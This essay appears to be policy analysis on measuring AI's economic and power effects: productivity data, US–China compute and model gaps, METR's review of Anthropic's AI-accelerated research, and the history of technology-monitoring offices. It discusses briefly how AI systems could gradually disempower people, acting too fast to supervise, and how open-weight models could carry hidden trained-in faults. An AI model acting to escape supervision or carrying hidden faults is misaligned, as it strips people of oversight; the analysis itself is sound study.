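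The Economist estimated AI's contribution to productivity from the increase in its use at work. The share of US working hours that involved generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI makes those hours 15–30% more productive, as studies of real workplaces suggest, the 1.6-point increase raises overall productivity by roughly 0.25–0.5%. The Economist considers this estimate too generous because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use.

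Some economists moved towards Brynjolfsson's view and others moved away from it. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas (2026) had at first seen no sign of AI in the national figures, but changed position in March after a large upward revision. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD calculated that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025 and had since fallen, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a July article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

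### What the later figures add

Productivity growth has picked up, but AI doesn't explain the timing very well. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, puts growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. The faster growth began while investment in AI was still small. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. It is also uncertain whether the pickup will last. With yearly noise of one percentage point, the simple test described earlier needs about eight years of data to confirm a rise of 0.7 percentage points, and only a little over four years have passed.

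Comparing industries could help, because if AI is raising productivity, growth should speed up most in the industries that use it most. Syverson found such a relationship, but it was too weak to rule out chance. It became more than twice as strong when he excluded retail, which uses little AI but sped up a lot, though dropping one industry because it doesn't fit the pattern is hard to justify. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that a few industries account for most of the gains and that AI adoption explains little of the overall change.

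The newest figures are for the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised this to 2.4%. It also raised annualized growth for the quarter from 3.6% to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The 0.3-point revision to the year-over-year figure is within the range that The Economist estimated for AI's entire contribution.

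These numbers look ordinary by long-run standards. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity was slightly lower than a year before.

US workers' share of income has reached a record low. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which they total less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labour's share at 52.7% for businesses outside farming, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

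A fall in labour's share of income doesn't show that AI is the cause, because the share falls whenever firms' prices rise faster than their labour cost per unit of output. Any increase in profit margins would therefore lower the share, as automation would. Labour cost per unit rose by 1.8% over the year, and profits per unit at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) separated AI's effect on spending from its effect on productivity. By the third quarter, data centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, the building boom raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the Council of Economic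 Advisers, called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". In the July article from Yicai, he had guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

The sceptics have the stronger case so far. US productivity growth rose after the pandemic, and AI may now be contributing, but nobody has shown that it explains most of the rise.

### Why early gains may not show

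Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock argue that official figures understate the early benefits of a major new technology and overstate the later ones, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve. To use AI well, a firm has to retrain people and reorganise their work, and accountants record this as a cost rather than an investment.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around AI.

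| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Recorded output per worker | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | −10% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1.15 | +28% |

If statisticians counted the redesign as an investment worth what it cost, output per worker would stay at 1.00 for the first two years and then rise by 15%. The recorded figures instead show a slump and then a boom. Part of the 15% is a return on the redesign, so not all of it comes from greater efficiency.

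There is some direct evidence for the early dip in productivity. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), cites a study of tens of thousands of American manufacturers in which those that adopted AI lost productivity at first and gained later. The gains can take a long time to appear. Electricity did not raise productivity growth in American factories until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power station opened.

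Weak productivity figures are consistent with both the J-curve and the view that AI has done little. Evidence from inside firms can help distinguish the two, since a hidden investment boom would require many people to be reorganising work. The Economist cites a survey in which executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in labour productivity. Most firms have therefore probably not begun the investment phase of the J-curve.

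Official statistics also miss some of what AI produces. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service among some 400 million weekly users, so consumer spending captured fewer than one in 25 users. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that, by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it. GDP does not include this value, which is equivalent to around 0.5% of GDP.

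Service output is also hard to measure because statisticians often infer it from revenue. A law firm that drafts 100 contracts at $1,000 each earns $100,000. If it then uses AI to draft 120 contracts at $800 each, its revenue drops to $96,000. If the official price index misses the price cut, recorded output falls by 4% even though the firm drafted 20% more contracts.

### Faster measures of AI use

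Survey results on AI use are available sooner than productivity figures and avoid some of these problems, but they depend heavily on what the surveys count. The table combines figures from The Economist and Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*.

| What the survey counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 78% | 2024 |
| Americans who use AI | 55% | August 2025 |
| American workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
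| Working-age Americans who use it every day | about 13% | 2025 |
| American working hours that involve it | 5.7% | mid-2025 |

A minister could quote any of these as "AI adoption". The last is the most useful for studying productivity, because a gain depends on how much work involves AI. The first is close to its maximum, so it will soon stop showing differences between countries.

The most frequent official source is the US Census Bureau's business survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) group it with other public indicators, including data-centre construction and computer investment. These should move before productivity does, whereas the Stanford tracker deliberately covers only direct economic effects. Soto and colleagues point out that the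 survey doesn't measure how intensively firms use AI. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that AI use among American firms was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives believed.

AI developers know much more about how people use their products. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, to occupations, and separates tasks people hand over entirely from those they work on with the model. But it covers only one company's customers, who may not be typical, and conversation records don't show whether the answers were useful.

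Payroll records are available even sooner, though they measure employment rather than output. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries Dashboard tracks monthly employment at 25,000 American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages the difference is small, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The lab also lists studies that reach different conclusions about the cause. One from Denmark found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.

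| Source | How soon it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official productivity figures | About five weeks after the quarter, then revised | Causes, free services, work on new processes |
| Census Bureau business survey | Every two weeks | How much each firm uses AI |
| Surveys of workers | Usually months later | Whether the time saved produces anything |
| Anthropic's usage data | Every few months | Rival models, value of the results |
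| ADP payroll data | Monthly | Output, firms outside the sample |

### Comparing countries

Most of these sources cover only the United States, and comparing national surveys is risky because their questions and timing differ. In Britain, about 20% of firms reported using or testing AI in two government surveys from 2023 and 2024, and at least half of the firms surveyed said that AI did not apply to them. Coyle and Poquiz note that one survey runs only every three years and the other had no guaranteed repeat.

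The newest comparison that avoids this problem is a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of businesses used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and American firms were ahead. This is the same survey in which nine in ten managers saw no measurable gain, so America's lead in adoption has not yet produced a clear lead in productivity.

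A regular international survey of the share of working hours that involve AI would be a better guide to a future productivity gap than the share of firms that use it. Suppose AI saves a fifth of the time in each hour that involves it. If one country raises the share of such hours from 5% to 15% while another goes from 5% to 8%, the first gains about 2% in productivity and the second about 0.6%, though both might report that nearly all their firms use AI.

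## Measuring shifts of power caused by AI

AI could shift power long before it changes productivity statistics. Power here means the ability to affect what others can do, often by withholding something they need. An intelligence agency that becomes able to read a rival's messages gains power immediately, while output per hour stays the same.

AI could shift power in at least three ways, and measuring each requires different evidence. For example, the United States could gain power relative to China while American officials lose power to American AI companies and ordinary Americans lose power to both.

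| Shift of power | Good evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From one state to another | AI lets one state do something important that the other can't, or deny the other something it needs | Bigger data centres, higher test scores |
| From governments to AI developers | Officials can't check a developer's claims, or can't do their own work without its models | The developer's size or rate of progress |
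| From people in general to AI systems and their owners | Income and decisions stop depending on what most people do or want | A falling labour share, more text written by AI |

Nearly all the published figures are of the weaker kind.

### Computing capacity

Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run AI, so a country's computing capacity should change before its models do. Data centres are also hard to hide. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to estimate the capacity of a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

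AI servers use far more power in the same space than ordinary ones, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, counted the cooling units on the campus's roofs and worked out how much computing equipment they could cool. One of the three zones had too few units for AI. The other two had four finished buildings that could power 286 megawatts of computing, and three of these appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's sales to estimate that the buildings held about 105,000 of its 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, a chip often used for comparison, so the site had the capacity of roughly 81,000 H100s.

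Huawei's Horinger site has about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate for Horinger ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, so the percentage could be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

By Cottier and Bye's figures, all 907,000 of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would together have only about 60% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Even many small sites running on these chips would therefore have less total capacity than that one site. The count excludes Huawei's older chips and any Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad.

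Other measures give very different ratios. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and put their total power capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Earlier published estimates for China differed by a factor of 15. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compared the computing power of the two companies' chips.

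| Measure | China as a share of the US figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centres | At least 43% | Includes ordinary data centres and ignores how good the chips are |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 7% | Compares only two sites |
| Computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's output | 4% | Nvidia sells its chips all over the world |

The chip figures are closest to what limits Chinese developers today. If China solves its chip problem, electricity will matter more, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes power supply as the area where China is ahead. But figures for a single chip component can exaggerate how quickly China is catching up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable high-speed memory to shrink to about a seventh of its present size between 2026 and 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per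 gigabyte of memory should roughly triple relative to Huawei's, so the overall gap would only about halve.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag this year has probably been shorter than its average.

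News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%, down from 9% in May. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported another record low, about 3%. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

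Percentage gaps between these ratings mean little, because they depend on where the scale starts. In the voters' ratings that Stanford HAI published, DeepSeek's score was 5.3% below Anthropic's. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 3.2%, but DeepSeek would win as many votes as before, because how often voters prefer one model to the other depends only on the difference in points.

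Months are a better unit, but analysts still have to decide how to count them. Suppose an American developer releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a Chinese developer releases one that scores 105 in October. The lag is nine months if analysts count from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and three months if they count from the July model, which it loses to. A straight line between the two American scores passes 105 in April, which gives a lag of six months. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* discusses all three methods and prefers smooth trend lines.

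Even a carefully measured lag can be misleading if the two sides improve at different rates. In this hypothetical example, the leader and the follower start with the same capability, but the leader's doubles every 6 months and the follower's every 12.

| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Months since the leader was at the follower's level | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
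|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 24 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

If "behind" means the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, the follower is 6 months behind after 6 months and 24 months behind after 24. Nobody can observe this time directly. At month 24, an analyst can see only that the follower has just matched the leader's model from month 12, and would report a lag of 12 months, which is half the time the follower will actually need.

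The gap in capability can also widen while the lag in time stays constant. If every model doubles in capability each year, a follower seven months behind has two-thirds of the leader's capability. If every model instead doubles every six months, a follower seven months behind has only 45% of the leader's capability. These numbers are only a rough guide, because capability has no agreed unit that doubles. Still, analysts could avoid the worst confusion by publishing each side's rate of improvement next to the lag.

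### Reliance on open-weight models

A country can also gain influence if foreigners come to depend on its models. Chinese developers have released several strong open-weight models, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Depending on these models is different from depending on Taiwanese chips, because a blockade would stop new chips from arriving, while a downloaded model keeps working and its developer can't take it back.

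The developer still has some influence, because users will want the next version and because it could have trained hidden faults into the model. Influence could also spread to hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run, and in some cases train, popular models.

Downloads are the easiest thing to count but a poor measure of dependence. A student who downloads a model ten times counts ten times as much as a bank that runs its whole customer service on one copy. Better measures would be the share of AI work in banks, hospitals and power companies that runs on foreign models, and how long those firms would need to switch. At present most of them could probably move to a closed American model that is better but more expensive, so their dependence is a financial risk rather than a safety risk. It would be much more serious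 if the American alternatives disappeared or fell behind.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Governments get most of their information about the newest models from the companies that build them. The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment, but used Anthropic's models for free in the analysis.

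METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Method | Rate of improvement since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
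| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR's staff guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The main estimate is that the rate rose to 1.9 times its old level. If they are right about AI's share, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times without AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

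Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers at Anthropic must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and more computing. If computing grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
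2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers must do four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May as weak evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. The second step also assumes that researchers' work counts for half. If it counts for two-thirds, they need to do only about three to five times as much. Cotra's figure is therefore a rough guess, but if it is nearly right, it matters for power. Cotra thinks Anthropic could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, and neither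 could a government.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

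Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased internal models are included. An official who relied on public rankings would therefore have missed the acceleration, no matter how good their statistical methods were.

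The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Suppose American companies use their best models privately for four months before releasing them, while Chinese companies release theirs immediately. A seven-month lag between public releases would then mean a real lag of 11 months.

Because of its wording, readers of the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could not tell how close the company was to a threshold in its safety policy, which is set at a twofold speedup of research by AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial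 compared with the uncertainty, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of the time was low.

This is good evidence that a developer can control what the public learns about its progress. It is much weaker evidence that governments have lost power to developers, because governments can demand information that outside evaluators can only request. Mowshowitz, for example, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. It would be a real sign of lost power if a company successfully refused such a demand, or if officials received the data but could not understand it without the company's help. Anthropic also allowed more scrutiny than it had to, and METR described its access as unprecedented, so outsiders may know even less about Anthropic's rivals.

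### Gradual disempowerment

People in general could also lose power to AI systems, even in a country that leads in AI and regulates its developers well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system trying to seize control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and provides the security, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens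 and tend to be less responsive to them.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose to one that does not, and a government that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its rivals. Remedies in one area can also cause trouble in another. For example, taxing AI companies to support people without jobs makes those people dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

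Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment, like Britain's decline, is hard to notice because incomes keep rising. Suppose people earn 60% of national income from work, and their pay grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 10%. After 20 years, their pay has risen by 81%, but their share of income has fallen to 16%.

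To detect the process, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring:

- AI's share of GDP, separately from labour and capital
- the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make
- how much money AI systems spend without supervision
- how much popular content people create, rather than AI
- how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are

Most shifts of power caused by AI would be hard to measure. If a manager approves every recommendation an AI system makes, company records will still show a human decision each time. A firm could test whether the manager is exercising judgment by inserting some bad recommendations and counting how many the manager rejects. Labour's share of income is much easier to measure, but it began falling long before generative AI, so a further fall would not confirm that AI is shifting power.

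*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while firms still need people for many tasks, institutions will continue to depend on people.

Critics can also reply that AI systems have owners. If the owners stay in control, power has passed to a small group of people, and governments already have tools for that, such as taxes and competition law. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power might concentrate in this way, but think AI systems may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise them.

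Voters might notice and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades. Still, many governments eventually restricted smoking despite opposition from a rich industry. Retired people also keep a great deal of political influence without working, and Norway stayed democratic after it struck oil. In both of those cases, though, the state still relied on a working population, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to end that reliance. Their argument gives good reasons to expect pressure in one direction, but much less reason to be confident about how far it will go.

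*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A focusing event would occur in that case, but too late to be of much use.

### Whether AI capability changes gradually

Test scores give reason to doubt that AI capability itself changes gradually. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but the model still scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, which is a very large rise in eight months.

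A jump in scores can come from steady improvement. Suppose the odds that a model solves a puzzle multiply by ten every two months.

| Month | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The model's odds of solving a puzzle multiply by ten every two months. Although this rate is constant, most of the change in the model's score happens in the middle four months. Each puzzle is either solved or not, just as a lake either freezes or doesn't. The improvement is steady, but it is too fast to be gradual in the sense of small steps over years.

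Once a test is saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, it no longer shows how far apart they are. If the leader scores 98% and the follower 95%, the gap is only three points, but the follower makes two and a half times as many mistakes. On an easy enough test, both score 100% even if the leader is far ahead. Saturation could explain some of the reported narrowing of the gap between American and Chinese models. METR warned that the tests behind its estimate for Anthropic are increasingly saturated.

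AI's capabilities are advancing quickly in 2026, but most of its effects, including those on productivity, are still gradual. Shifts of power can happen at either speed. An advantage that depends on millions of firms and workers will build slowly, while one that depends on a single model, such as the ability to break into a rival's computers, could arrive in a few months. A government that reviewed AI each March would have recorded a score of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 and would probably find the test obsolete at its next review.

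## What bodies that monitor technology have achieved

A government that reviews a technology only now and then can easily miss a slow change in it, so several governments have set up bodies to keep watch. Four questions help to judge them:

- **Does the body have a lasting mandate?** A gap that opens over 20 years will outlast a one-year project.
- **Can it see non-public data?** Public rankings did not reveal the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic.
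- **Is it independent?** Officials tend to redefine or suppress measures that embarrass them.
- **Does anyone have to respond?** The Defense Science Board described the danger to American chip supplies in 2005, but neither Congress nor the White House had to answer.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because lawmakers depended on the executive branch for advice about science. The office's legal task was to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

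Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, sat on the board of the US Office of Technology Assessment. Committee chairs requested most of its studies. For each study, a team of two to six people consulted outside experts, held workshops and sent drafts to reviewers. The final report usually set out options and left the choice to Congress. Federal agencies had to give the office any information it asked for, and the board could issue subpoenas.

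One of its studies, *Making Things Better* (1990), dealt with the decline of American manufacturing and was part of a series requested by three congressional committees. In the foreword, the office's director, John Gibbons, wrote that Japanese manufacturers were passing American ones in one field after another, most recently semiconductors. He called for higher saving, a smaller federal deficit and more joint research with industry. Paul Krugman, who later attacked the idea of national competitiveness, was one of the outside advisers, though advisers did not have to endorse the report.

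This warning came late, three years after the Defense Science Board raised the alarm about chips and after American chipmakers had begun to recover. Gibbons's remark that South Korea and Taiwan were "coming up fast" has proved much more accurate.

It is hard to trace any law to the report. Gibbons became President Clinton's science adviser in 1993, and the administration expanded federal support for commercial technology, but that policy had many other supporters.

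The clearest evidence on the quality of the office's work comes from an internal review, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Five staff members examined 18 reports and found that:

- a report took 24 months on average
- seven of the 18 had lapses of objectivity, some of them minor
- about eight contained little or no analysis of the options they listed
- the 13 reports about an existing problem had better analysis than the five about a new technology.

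The last result is discouraging for early warning, though five reports are a small sample. The 18 may also have been better than average, because the office's own managers chose them.

The review also found that some reports had influenced legislation. A report on hazardous cargo suggested a national licence with special training for truck drivers, and this became federal law a few years later. In several other cases, Congress drew heavily on a report when it passed a law about five years later.

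Critics complained most often that the office was slow. A Congress lasts two years, so a chair who requested a report on the first day might receive it as the term ended. A two-year wait does little harm when the subject is a slowly widening productivity gap, but a two-year-old report on AI would describe models that hardly anyone still uses. The office could work faster when it had to, and one experienced analyst finished a study of Moon and Mars exploration in about six months.

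In an annual report, the Office of Technology Assessment said it had foreseen part of the Soviet decline, having projected in 1981 that falling oil and gas output would loosen Moscow's economic grip on Eastern Europe. That grip did loosen, but Soviet gas output rose throughout the 1980s, and the 1986 fall in world oil prices did more to cut Moscow's export earnings.

### Why Congress stopped paying

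Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising smaller government, and the office, which cost about $22 million a year, was an easy place to start cutting. They mainly argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* recounts that the Senate Republican Policy Committee thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of the office's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who led the cut in the House, made a similar argument but admitted that the office had "done a good job".

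Some Republicans also thought the office was biased. In the 1980s it had doubted that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work, and the Heritage Foundation and Senator Jesse Helms accused it of political motives. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that the office was simply reporting that the technology would not perform as claimed.

The way the office worked may have hurt it more than any single report did. It served committee chairs and its own board, so most members of Congress had little to do with it. In the House, all of those chairs had been Democrats since the office opened. When the majority changed, few of the new leaders had ever relied on it.

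The history of the US Office of Technology Assessment suggests that a legal mandate does not last without continued funding. The office closed on 29 September 1995, although Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget left the money out.

GAO has taken over part of the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a science office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. GAO also comes closest to having readers who must respond, because federal agencies must tell Congress within 180 days what they have done about its recommendations. But its technology assessments usually offer options instead of recommendations, so agencies seldom have to respond to them.

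### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment began work in 1973, comparing American and Soviet military power for the defense secretary. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes how the office's founding director, Andrew Marshall, developed its method. A net assessment compares both sides' forces, spending and technology over many years to identify lasting strengths and weaknesses and which way the balance is moving. Marshall ran the office until 2015, so he could follow trends that most officials see only a small part of.

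The best-known success concerns the share of Soviet output spent on the military, which the CIA put at roughly 6–8% in the early 1970s. Marshall thought that the CIA was underestimating the spending and overestimating the economy, both of which would make the share look too small. For example, if the CIA estimated spending at 70 and output at 1,000, the share would be 7%. If spending were really 100 and output only 700, it would be about 14%.

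In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate to 11–13%, largely because new intelligence showed that Soviet weapons cost more than the agency had assumed. Marshall had been right that the earlier estimate was too low. The error mattered because a rival that spends twice the supposed share on arms is under much more strain. Marshall was not the only critic, however, and the new intelligence probably did more than his arguments to change the figure. Outsiders cannot calculate the office's success rate because so much of its work is secret.

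The office's position was always fragile. Its influence depended on each defense secretary's priorities and relationship with the director, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), which notes that Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on Marshall. Defense Daily's *Forbes Concerned OSD Restricting Office Of Net Assessment’s Role* reports that one lawmaker worried Pentagon leaders were limiting the office to stop it from questioning their direction.

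On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment to close, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime critic, called the office "wasteful and ineffective". The Independent reports his claim that closing it would save over $20 million a year, about 0.002% of the Pentagon's budget. *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the Pentagon said it would rebuild the office around its own strategic priorities.

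A single memo was enough to shut the office, which had followed military trends for half a century, and its present status is unclear. According to the *Office of Net Assessment* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, it was restored with a smaller budget. But in June 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) listed Net Assessment among its "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both could be true if the Pentagon revived the office without the old director's post.

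### Ten data sets that missed offshoring

Even a permanent and independent body can't follow a trend if nobody collects data on it. For *Data Dearth in Offshore Outsourcing* (2004), Senator Lieberman's office looked for federal figures on how many American jobs were moving abroad. It examined five data sets from the Department of Labor and five from the Department of Commerce, none of which was designed for this purpose.

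| Data | What the figures could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of mass layoffs | Jobs that large employers moved abroad | Ignored layoffs of fewer than 50 people |
| Applications for aid from workers who lost jobs to trade | Losses by industry, state and foreign country | Mostly excluded services; unpublished after 2002 |
| Survey of displaced workers | Whether people found new jobs, and at what pay | Did not separate offshoring from other causes |
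| Investment by multinational firms | Employment at home and abroad | Came out 18 months late |
| Imports of services | Spending on foreign services | Did not show whether Americans had done the work before |

For the first quarter of 2004, the mass-layoff survey found 4,633 workers who had lost their jobs because work moved abroad. Researchers at Cornell and the University of Massachusetts searched news reports for the same months and confirmed that at least 25,000 jobs had moved abroad. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because the survey included only people who had been out of work for more than 30 days. But the numbers were so far apart that nobody could tell from them whether offshoring was a small problem or a large one.

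The survey was especially bad at detecting slow change. If a firm with 400 workers moves 200 jobs to India in one month, the survey can record all 200. If the firm moves ten a month for 20 months, it never reaches 50 layoffs within five weeks, so the survey records none.

The most useful figures were already in the Labor Department's files. Between 1994 and 2002 the department published details of jobs lost to trade with Mexico and Canada, which it collected through an aid programme for workers. Congress then merged the programme into a larger one, and the department stopped publishing the details, although workers still filled in the forms. Resuming publication would have cost far less than a new survey.

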